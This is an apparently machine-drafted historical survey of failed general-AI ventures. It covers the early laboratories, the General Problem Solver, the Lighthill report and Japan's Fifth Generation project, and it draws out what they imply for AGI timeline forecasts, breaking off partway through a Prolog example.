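# Past attempts to build general AI and what their failures tell us about forecasting AGI

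## What a general AI venture is, and how its forecast can fail

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. A chess program that can beat every living person at chess cannot prepare a tax return. An AGI could prepare the return, find the mistake in a proof and plan a research project, and it could take up an unfamiliar kind of work much as a capable new employee does. Attempts to build such a machine are as old as the field of artificial intelligence, which dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Governments, companies and private institutes have funded attempts ever since. Some of the field's founders thought that a couple of decades might be enough.

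The dates that early forecasters gave for general AI passed without anyone building it, and anyone who forecasts AGI today is likely to be reminded of this. The usual argument is that people have repeatedly oversold AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this argument in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the old ventures were trying to do and how they failed.

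### The terms

Researchers do not agree on where general intelligence begins. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in current use. (The researchers work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it.) OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the plain sense above. Other definitions require the mental range of a well-educated adult, or an AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

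The choice of milestone moves the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because a system may exist inside one company for years before it affects employment figures.

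Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, counts any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains as AGI. The journalist Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, since they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating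 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test of general intelligence is widely accepted.

A timeline forecast is a statement of when AGI will exist, or of how probable it is by a given year. Some forecasts are easier to prove wrong than others. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1962 he put an explosion of machine-made science at 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed, so the forecasts can be checked. John McCarthy, who started Stanford's AI project, told a reporter in 1977 that it would take five to 500 years, a range that doesn't end until 2477. Muehlhauser traced both men's remarks to their original sources.

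An AI winter is a period when funding and interest in AI fall sharply after disappointed promises. The phrase came from within the field. At a 1984 panel, while money was pouring into AI, the researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues that expectations were too high and that they should discipline themselves to avoid one. Historians date the winters differently. Some start the first near 1973, when the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI funding and a hostile report led the British government to stop supporting the subject at all but two universities. But Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who also wrote a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 boom times. So saying that a project "died in the AI winter" at best partly explains what happened to it.

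Two broad methods recur among the ventures. One is symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules written by people to symbols. A symbolic medical program might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", along with several hundred others, and reach a diagnosis by chaining them together. Programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field are called expert systems, and companies bought many of them in the 1980s.

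Instead of such rules, a neural network has simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A training procedure adjusts the strengths, example after example, until the network's answers are close to the right ones, so nobody has to be able to explain how the task is done. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that this approach had a long-range future but would probably bring nothing spectacular for a decade or two. The simulated networks of the time had at most a few thousand units. The large language models of the 2020s are neural networks.

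### Which efforts count

A general AI venture is an organised, funded effort whose stated aim is general machine intelligence or a direct step towards it. The aim has to be explicit because most AI projects have never aimed at either. A team that builds a better translation program and stops there, for example, has not failed to build AGI. The venture need not use the term "AGI", which the founders of the field did not use. Musser recounts that a small group of outsiders used it in the 1990s before business leaders took it up. A direct step is something the participants themselves considered a necessary part of a general machine, such as a store of everyday knowledge.

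Money also matters. A lone theorist with a manuscript can be wrong without anybody having tried the idea. When a project pays for salaries and computers over several years, the idea gets some sort of trial, and somebody has to justify the expense in writing.

The last requirement is a record of what participants expected, preferably made at the time, because later quotations are unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. People still repeat the quotation, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found good reason to distrust the article, which among other errors gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

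Some of the cases fit this rule loosely. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s aimed to build intelligent computers, but it also covered chip design and better ways for people to use machines. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of those years was mostly about saleable expert systems, not human-level machines. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computer power. Europe's Human Brain Project set out to simulate a brain, as much for medicine as for AI. The leaders of the first AI laboratories did want general intelligence, but most of the laboratories' publications don't estimate how long it would take. This report includes loose cases because people cite them as failures of AGI and because they tested real methods. But a missed target in such a project is weaker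 evidence about AGI forecasts, since the participants had promised something else.

No list of ventures is complete. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated Baum's search from three years earlier. They found many projects that the first search had missed, and they asked readers to treat their own count as a lower bound. Since two dedicated searches could not be sure of finding every active project, nobody will find every defunct one. The missing projects are probably not a random sample. A company that made grand public promises leaves press coverage, while a team that worked quietly and gave up may leave nothing, so the surviving record is likely to make past ventures look more boastful than they were on average.

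### Five questions for each venture

The ventures differ too much for one score to compare them. The same questions fit them all, however.

1. What did the participants promise, and by when? A proposal to a funder, a speech and a private guess can give three different dates, and the proposal usually has the strongest reason to be bold.

2. On what grounds? Participants may have extrapolated a trend, generalised from a working program, relied on a theory of how minds work, or simply felt confident. The grounds matter more than the date for anyone who wants to learn from the case, because a new forecast may or may not share them.

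3. What could the system do when somebody measured it? Many early demonstrations used toy problems, small tidy tasks that the researchers had chosen because the method could handle them. Measurement has not become simple since. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with software that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as the AGI Society reports. The organisation behind the test cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

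4. What ended the effort? The proximate cause is the event that closed it: an investor withdrew, or a programme reached its last budget year. The underlying cause is the reason it had not succeeded by then. A venture that runs out of money in its twelfth year has a proximate cause in the bank balance and very likely an underlying one in the laboratory.

5. What became of the method? Other people may have abandoned it, absorbed it into ordinary software, or made it work twenty years later on faster machines. The answer often arrives long after the obituaries, and it can change the verdict.

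### Organisation, method and date

"It failed" can mean that the organisation collapsed, that the method could not do the job, or that the predicted date was too early. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between these, although the lessons from each are quite different. The following cases are invented.

A start-up hires forty engineers to build a general reasoning program. Fourteen months later its only investor, a property company, goes bankrupt, and the engineers find other jobs. Nobody has yet run the program on a serious test. The organisation has failed, but we have learned almost nothing about whether the program would have worked.

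A national institute receives all its funding on time for ten years. Its staff write rules for understanding ordinary conversation, but each rule needs exceptions, which need exceptions of their own. By the tenth year the program has twenty times as many rules as in the third, but it handles new conversations no better. The method has failed despite good management and plenty of money.

Suppose a university group announces in 1990 that its learning program will hold a sensible conversation by 2000. In 2000 the program produces gibberish. In 2018 a former student runs nearly the same program on much faster computers, with far more text to learn from, and it holds a sensible conversation. The group's method was sound, but its forecast was wrong by eighteen years.

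The collapse of one organisation is weak evidence about how hard AGI is, though if many companies run out of money before they have anything to show, that at least hints at the cost. A failed method is strong evidence against any new forecast that relies on the same method. It is weaker evidence against a forecast that relies on a different one, but it still shows that competent people can believe for years in something that does not work. A wrong date is evidence about forecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite analyses in which people tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. That habit would undermine their forecasts if it is real, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and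 2012.

A missed deadline doesn't by itself show whether the method was bad or the predicted date was too early. Neural networks are a clear example. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple versions of these networks could not do certain things, and according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, research funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing. An observer in 1975 would reasonably have concluded that the approach had failed, but half a century later it underlies every leading AI system. The opposite mistake is also possible. A firm with a hopeless method may survive by selling something else, and people then take its survival as a sign that the idea was good.

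### What a list of failures cannot prove

Any invention that took a long time to get working has a list of failures behind it. On 8 December 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, with $50,000 from the US War Department, fell into the Potomac River for the second time. The Wright brothers flew nine days later. The list of failed flying machines was long and accurate by then, but no one could have used it to predict whether the Wrights would succeed.

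Part of the trouble is that a collection of failed AI ventures includes no successes to compare them with. Even if every failed venture had confident founders, generous backers and an impressive demonstration, successful ventures may have had them too, in which case these traits don't help us tell the two groups apart. This distortion, which comes from choosing cases by their outcome, is called a selection effect. The remedy is to ask the same five questions about ventures that survived, such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

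The failures on the list may not be independent. Several ventures of one period may have used the same kind of program on the same kind of computer, with founders who had trained in the same few departments. If the shared approach was bound to fail, ten closures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The record is still useful. It refutes the argument that AGI must be close because eminent researchers say so and serious institutions are paying for it, since eminent researchers said so in the 1960s, with government money. It should also somewhat lower confidence in any forecast whose author cannot explain what has changed. But it can't show how well calibrated AGI forecasts are. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about a fifth of the days to which they gave a 20 per cent chance of rain, but Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to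 check this way. A sceptic who wants to use the old ventures against a new forecast therefore has to look at the grounds for that forecast and find a case in which the same grounds proved unsound.

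## The first AI laboratories, 1956–1974

The earliest forecasters of general AI could point to a working program. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw at RAND and Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in symbolic logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes a test on the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's classic work on logic. The program proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each, on a computer that performed some 15,000 operations a second.

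The researchers estimated that a program trying every possible proof in turn would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The Logic Theorist avoided most of that work by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. But its success and speed depended on which earlier theorems it could use. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it could use all the theorems before it, but found no proof without them. With just one earlier theorem, it took fifteen minutes, about ninety times as long, and the proof had three steps instead of one.

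Newell and Simon made Carnegie one of the leading AI laboratories of the 1960s. Minsky worked at MIT, McCarthy at Stanford, and Donald Michie in Edinburgh. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to produce a fully intelligent machine within ten years, an aim that seemed reasonable then. Because Moravec was writing 25 years later, his account is weak evidence of what McCarthy expected at the time.

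### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's heuristics worked only for logic. In its successor, the same three researchers separated the problem-solving method from knowledge of any particular subject, so they named it the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Users first had to describe a subject in terms of objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess, for example, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves.

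Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, explained the central method, means-ends analysis, with the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the shop he needs one, so he looks for a means of communication and finds a telephone. Each obstacle becomes a smaller goal, which the father works on before returning to the larger one.

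GPS did the same with logical expressions. In one of the paper's examples, P, Q and R stand for statements that may be true or false, and the task is to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS can use twelve rules, three of which matter here. Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Rule 5 rewrites "A or B" as "not (not-A and not-B)". Rule 6 rewrites "if A then B" as "not-A or B".

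1. GPS compares the two expressions as wholes. R is on the left in one and on the right in the other, which is a difference of position. A table written by the researchers lists rule 1 among the rules that change position. GPS applies it and gets "(if not-P then Q) and R".

2. It compares again. The right-hand sides now match, but the left-hand sides have different connectives, "if ... then" in one and "or" in the other. The table offers rule 5 first. Rule 5 needs an "or" to start from, so GPS would first have to turn the "if ... then" into an "or", which is the very thing it is trying to do. It drops rule 5 because the new subgoal is no easier than the old one.

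3. The table's next suggestion is rule 6, which fits. Two nots cancel, so the result is "(P or Q) and R".

4. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. GPS applies rule 1 inside the brackets, gets "(Q or P) and R", finds this identical to the target and stops.

The whole process took 16 goals and subgoals. With a different set of rules, the same method proved a trigonometric identity in 33. So GPS was general in the sense its inventors intended.

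However, people did much of the thinking before GPS ran. They chose the objects and rules, decided which kinds of difference counted, ranked them by importance and supplied the table that matched differences to rules. Newell and colleagues thought it would be easy to write a program that worked out the table. They also had some hope that GPS could handle everyday common-sense thinking. But to solve the nursery-school problem, GPS would have needed somebody to tell it that cars reduce distance, that repair shops stock batteries and that people can make requests by telephone, along with any other facts that might matter in other situations.

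### The combinatorial explosion

At every step of a problem there are several things to try, and each leads to a new situation with several options of its own. If there are *b* options at each step and the solution is *d* steps long, the number of possible sequences is *b* to the power *d*. Researchers call *b* the branching factor and *d* the depth. The logic problem above had twelve rules and a solution of three steps, so a program choosing blindly would face 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 sequences. (The true number is higher, because a rule can often apply to more than one part of an expression.)

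The next table continues the sum. It assumes, very generously, that the computer can check a whole sequence in a single operation.

| Steps in the solution | Possible sequences | Time at 15,000 a second | Time on a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,728 | 0.1 seconds | too short to notice |
| 6 | 3 million | 3 minutes | too short to notice |
| 10 | 62 billion | 48 days | 4 seconds |
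| 15 | 15,000 trillion | 33,000 years | 12 days |
| 20 | 3.8 billion trillion | 8 billion years | 8,000 years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. The computers of the period were slow, but a millionfold increase in speed adds only five or six steps to the longest problem that blind search can solve. The explosion also explains why toy problems misled people. When a program solved a three-step problem in a tenth of a second, it seemed that a fifteen-step problem would take only a little longer.

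Heuristics reduce the branching factor, which postpones the combinatorial explosion but doesn't prevent it. If a good rule of thumb narrows twelve options to two at each step, a fifteen-step problem has 32,768 sequences, which the slow machine can search in about two seconds. But at fifty steps, the same machine would again need more than two thousand years.

GPS also reduced its search by planning. It solved a simplified version of the problem first, ignoring details such as the order of symbols, and then used that solution as an outline. Splitting a ten-step problem into two of five steps cuts the number of possible sequences to search from 62 billion to about half a million. But a plan made without the details may be impossible to carry out once they are restored. In the published example, the first plan failed for this reason and GPS had to try another.

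They acknowledged the difficulty in their 1959 paper, ending its list of open questions by describing problem solving as a battle between methods of selection and an exponentially growing space of possibilities.

### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contains four predictions for the next ten years: that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, that one would discover and prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The speech's only claim about general intelligence had no date. Simon said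 that the range of problems machines could handle would come to match that of the human mind "in a visible future".

Simon's evidence in the speech was the Logic Theorist and a few other programs. One program could learn to tell the letter A from the letter O, another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and a third played a fair game of checkers. A computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint. Simon warned his audience that such examples were still very few. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts from the speech.

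He also claimed that computers were starting to solve what he called ill-structured problems. A problem could be ill-structured because it involved words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, because its goal was vague, or because nobody had a practical procedure for computing the answer. The Logic Theorist, whose goals were precise, was evidence only about problems of the last kind. GPS had the same limit. *General Problem Solver*, a reference entry on the program, describes it as usable only for well-defined problems such as logic proofs, geometry and word puzzles.

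The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an e-mail exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, Simon called the four predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work that a man can do. People often quote this as a forecast of AGI by 1980. Muehlhauser found the surrounding passage less clear, because Simon went on to predict which jobs people would still hold. He expected people to keep an advantage in work on rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Simon was therefore not predicting a world without work, as the quoted sentence alone can suggest.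 The passage changes his technical forecast less, because he thought people would keep those jobs where machines were relatively worse, which is compatible with machines being able to do them.

I. J. Good gave more of his reasoning than most forecasters. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that general AI would take twenty years and allowed that this could be out by a factor of one and a half either way, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that general AI was possible within a hundred years at all, which he thought only "odds on", and later summaries tend to omit this condition. He counted the billions of neurons in the human cortex as a reason to doubt an early date. His reasons to expect one were that electronic parts might soon be a million times faster than neurons, that natural evolution was wasteful compared with deliberate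 design, and that existing programs had already had limited success.

Five years later, Good gave a clearer picture of the machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964). He defined it as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, to learn through reward and punishment somewhat as a child does, and to handle ordinary language with ease. This describes the approach that came to lead the field in the 2020s remarkably well. He also thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but because he was right about much of the method, his case is a poor fit for the view that the early optimists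 simply misunderstood the problem.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain outside the reach of machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. A quotation in *Life* that he denied is better known. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office. Bert Raphael, one of the Shakey researchers, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that Darrach had never seen a demonstration, because the team was changing computers during his visit. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, but the historian Daniel Crevier found that it could barely get down a straight corridor.

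Minsky's denial also needs checking. In the 1990s he recalled sharing McCarthy's view that a truly intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so it does not establish what he thought in 1970. The 1967 passage is much better evidence of his opinions in that period than either the magazine or his later recollection, because he wrote it himself and published it at the time, and it is bold enough to support his critics' case.

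The few researchers who are often quoted may not represent their profession. The earliest known survey dates from 1972, when Michie collected answers from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. By 1972 many researchers had already had disappointing results, so the same people might have been more optimistic in 1962. Still, the largest group chose a date after 2022, which was right unless one counts the first large language models as AGI.

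### Why they were optimistic

The first reason was that programs already did things that had seemed to require intelligence. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that a program that proved theorems in plane geometry worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He thought that GPS might remove some of the restrictions that kept such programs to narrow areas. But he also cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and he used the delay to argue that people and computers should work together in the meantime.

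Chess had a special place in these hopes. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that young researchers openly believed whoever captured the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. They thought a few great principles governed all intelligent behaviour, so chess was as good a place as any to look for them. Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997 was a fairly direct test of this idea, and general intelligence did not follow. A simpler objection was already available in the 1950s, since many brilliant people are mediocre at chess and many brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional.

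Many also thought that psychology would soon explain how people think, and that programmers could then copy it. Newell, Shaw and Simon had students solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and designed GPS to follow the steps that the students described. Newell and Simon (1975) later stated the theory behind this work as a hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores symbols and has processes for combining and changing them, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If this is true, an ordinary computer with enough memory could be generally intelligent if it were organised properly. They stressed that the hypothesis could be false. But even if it was true, it did not indicate how much organising remained, which forecasters would need to know to predict a date.

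### Dreyfus

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, attacked these grounds for optimism in a paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. In game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition, he saw quick success on simple tasks bring great excitement, and then progress slow or stop when researchers tried harder ones. The optimists took the early success as a first step toward their goal. Dreyfus compared them to the alchemists, who had also had some encouraging early results.

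Dreyfus thought progress had stalled because people do not solve hard problems by running through possibilities. A strong chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board and notices that one area looks interesting before counting out any moves. Someone listening to an ambiguous sentence usually takes the right meaning from the situation without considering the others. A person with a difficult problem can often see what is essential in it, whereas GPS relied on its inventors to decide in advance which differences were important. He doubted that explicit rules applied to separate facts could reproduce any of these abilities.

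AI researchers took Dreyfus's criticism badly. Papert answered with an MIT memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. Dreyfus had scorned the standard of computer chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to MacHack, a program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt. His loss delighted AI researchers and suggested that he had underrated how far search could go, but it had little bearing on whether the same methods would work for language or everyday life.

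Dreyfus was right that the rule-based programs of his day would not grow into general intelligence. His doubts about what digital computers can do have held up less well, because large language models run on digital hardware and cope with ambiguity and context without hand-written rules. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found the critique persuasive in 1965, but says he can't be confident of that.

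### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the government body that paid for most university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, and Edinburgh was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for advice. He spent two months reading about the field and writing to researchers. The council published his sceptical survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

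Lighthill approved of using computers to automate particular tasks and to model the nervous system. He also described a "bridge" category between the two, which he called building robots. It covered any program or device that mimicked human abilities without being useful in itself. He concluded that this work did not contribute enough to the other two categories to justify its cost.

His evidence was that programs did well when they contained detailed knowledge of one subject, while programs meant to be general did badly on real problems. His best example of a successful program was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. After some twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played like a decent member of an English county club, and most of their skill came from the human judgement written into them. He singled out one general cause,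 the failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He wrote that general-purpose problem solving "seems as remote as ever".

The most impressive counterexample was a new program by Terry Winograd of MIT that conversed about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, carried out orders and requested clarification of ambiguous ones. Lighthill admired it greatly. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a table-top, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider world.

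Lighthill's own forecasts were mixed. Scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He agreed with those who thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, highly general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge, and he was right. But he also thought handwriting recognition looked completely out of reach, and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

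Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that the middle category had its own purpose, discovering the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He argued that the B Lighthill used for "bridge" and "building robots" should stand for basic research. McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, also objected that Lighthill had judged AI by its service to industry and biology and had left no place for its main scientific activity, the study of problem solving in its own right. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems as a triumph of ordinary engineering. McCarthy answered that they relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that a plane landing on an unknown dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

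McCarthy objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. The papers on GPS support him. But knowing about the problem did not mean researchers could overcome it, and McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics.

McCarthy conceded that every now and then somebody invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once it has the relevant knowledge. He named GPS among the examples and said that belief in it had led to published predictions with dates. He wrote that the inventors had been mistaken and asked future ones to state their hopes more cautiously. He also complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something for the first time and publishes the fact without explaining how the program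 works or what anyone can learn from it. Yet he still thought it most likely that one general scheme would eventually prove adequate. He mentioned that he stood to lose £250 if chess programs had not improved enough by 1978, and he later lost that bet to the Scottish chess master David Levy.

The two men largely agreed that general programs had not worked. They disagreed about whether the search for general principles deserved funding when it had produced no applications, and the man advising the funder had the advantage in that dispute.

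### The money, and the date of the winter

The published survey contained no costed recommendations, and Lighthill left out his comments on particular British projects. Even so, according to the introduction to the online edition of the *Lighthill Report*, it caused a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade in the British academic establishment, including the council itself. Research continued on a small scale. The next major effort began only after a review meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey programme, a national computing research scheme.

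The causes were different in the United States. In 1966 a committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The cuts at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, followed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the agency to fund research with a military mission in place of more basic work. The amendment was a proximate cause, and it would have reduced funding for basic AI research even if GPS had been doing well. The underlying cause was disappointing results, which left the laboratories with little of military use to offer.

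Historians' dates for the first AI winter depend on which of these events they emphasise. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard textbook, start their "dose of reality" with the translation report of 1966, while others give 1973. The computer designer Danny Hillis's memory conflicts with both dates. He visited MIT's laboratory in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were looking harder and the methods did not seem to work on larger ones. Nilsson acknowledged that the amendment and the Lighthill report hurt basic research, but he argued that the promise of applications kept total funding up.

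These accounts conflict less if we consider what the money was for. Nilsson himself wrote that the field turned from general problem-solving systems to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because general systems were very hard to build. So funding for AI as a whole may have dipped only briefly, while the attempt to build a general machine lost most of its supporters. Some left because their own programs had stopped improving, regardless of funding.

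After GPS, Newell concentrated on the inflexibilities that kept it and the other early programs from becoming a general theory of mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024). He and his colleagues built a successor named Soar, and his last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, appeared in 1990, about thirty years after GPS.

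## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American response, 1982–1993

In 1979, while American researchers were turning from general problem solvers to expert programs, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began studying what kind of computer should come next. Its committees met well over a hundred times. The industry grouped computers into generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips holding very large numbers of circuits. The planners therefore called the next machine the fifth generation. They announced it at an international conference in October 1981, and in 1982 MITI and private companies set up an institute, ICOT, to develop it. In 1983 the United States started its own programme, partly in reply, and went on to spend more than twice as much as Japan did.

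### What MITI planned

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account of the plan by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leading researchers. Almost every computer of the time had one processor that carried out instructions one after another. MITI wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors working at once and a step of logical inference as its basic operation. The target speed was between 100 million and a billion inferences a second. ICOT had three years to develop the basic technology, four to build parts of the system and three to assemble the prototype. MITI later added an eleventh year.

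ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, began with about forty engineers and scientists, all under 35, whom Japan's computer companies lent him for three years at a time. Around 100 young engineers worked on the project in all (Ishikawa 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*).

National standing was one of the project's motives. In *Report*, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) quoted notes he had written about the project's aims at its start. He had written that ICOT would build hardware and software for the major computer applications of the next decade, and that Japan wanted to refute the accusation that it only exploited knowledge from abroad, which required original research.

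### What foreigners thought Japan had promised

Gaines recalled in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the announcement shocked Western computer scientists, because nobody had expected it from Japan and AI did not yet have that kind of official standing in the West. He quoted Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired ICOT's main committee, as writing that in the new systems "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". Gaines took this as a remark about ease of use, since the rest of the sentence is about how people and machines communicate, but other readers could easily take it as a promise of human-level AI within ten years.

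Some of the alarm arose because much of the press confused the Fifth Generation project with another project MITI was funding, a conventional supercomputer meant to do ten billion arithmetic operations a second.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known builder of expert systems, did most to turn surprise at the Japanese project into a political issue. In a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, he predicted that Japan would largely succeed and that America would fall behind in computing unless it made a similar effort. He wanted a national plan, "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future", according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

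John McCarthy visited ICOT and was less impressed. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he called building the parallel machines a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed. But he doubted that ICOT could make computers process knowledge intelligently within ten years, because giving machines common sense required scientific discoveries that no one could schedule. When he asked who at ICOT was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

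Fuchi, who was in charge of the project, told Creative Computing (1984) that he had long held "a very skeptical opinion of AI", although he did not think it impossible. He had made a measurable promise about inference speed and a vague one about "knowledge information processing". Many of the people abroad who feared or admired the project took the vague one to mean general intelligence.

### The bet on logic

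To build its machine, MITI seemed to need a good way for programs to represent and use knowledge, and a good way for programmers to divide work among a thousand processors. ICOT's researchers thought that logic programming could provide both. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer runs it by looking for a proof. The researchers began with Prolog, a logic programming language that grew out of European work on machine translation.

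Here is a complete Prolog program about an invented family. ":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capitalized words are blanks to fill in.

```
parent(hana, aiko).
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first line means that Hana is a parent of Aiko. The last line means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. We can ask for Hana's grandchild by typing `grandparent(hana, Who)`.

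1. Prolog finds that the last line fits the question and fills in Hana for X. It now has to find a child of Hana, and then a child of that child.

2. It reads the facts from the top. The first one fits, so it guesses that Y is Aiko.

3. It looks for a child of Aiko and finds none.

4. It withdraws the guess, goes back and tries the next fact, which makes Y Ken.

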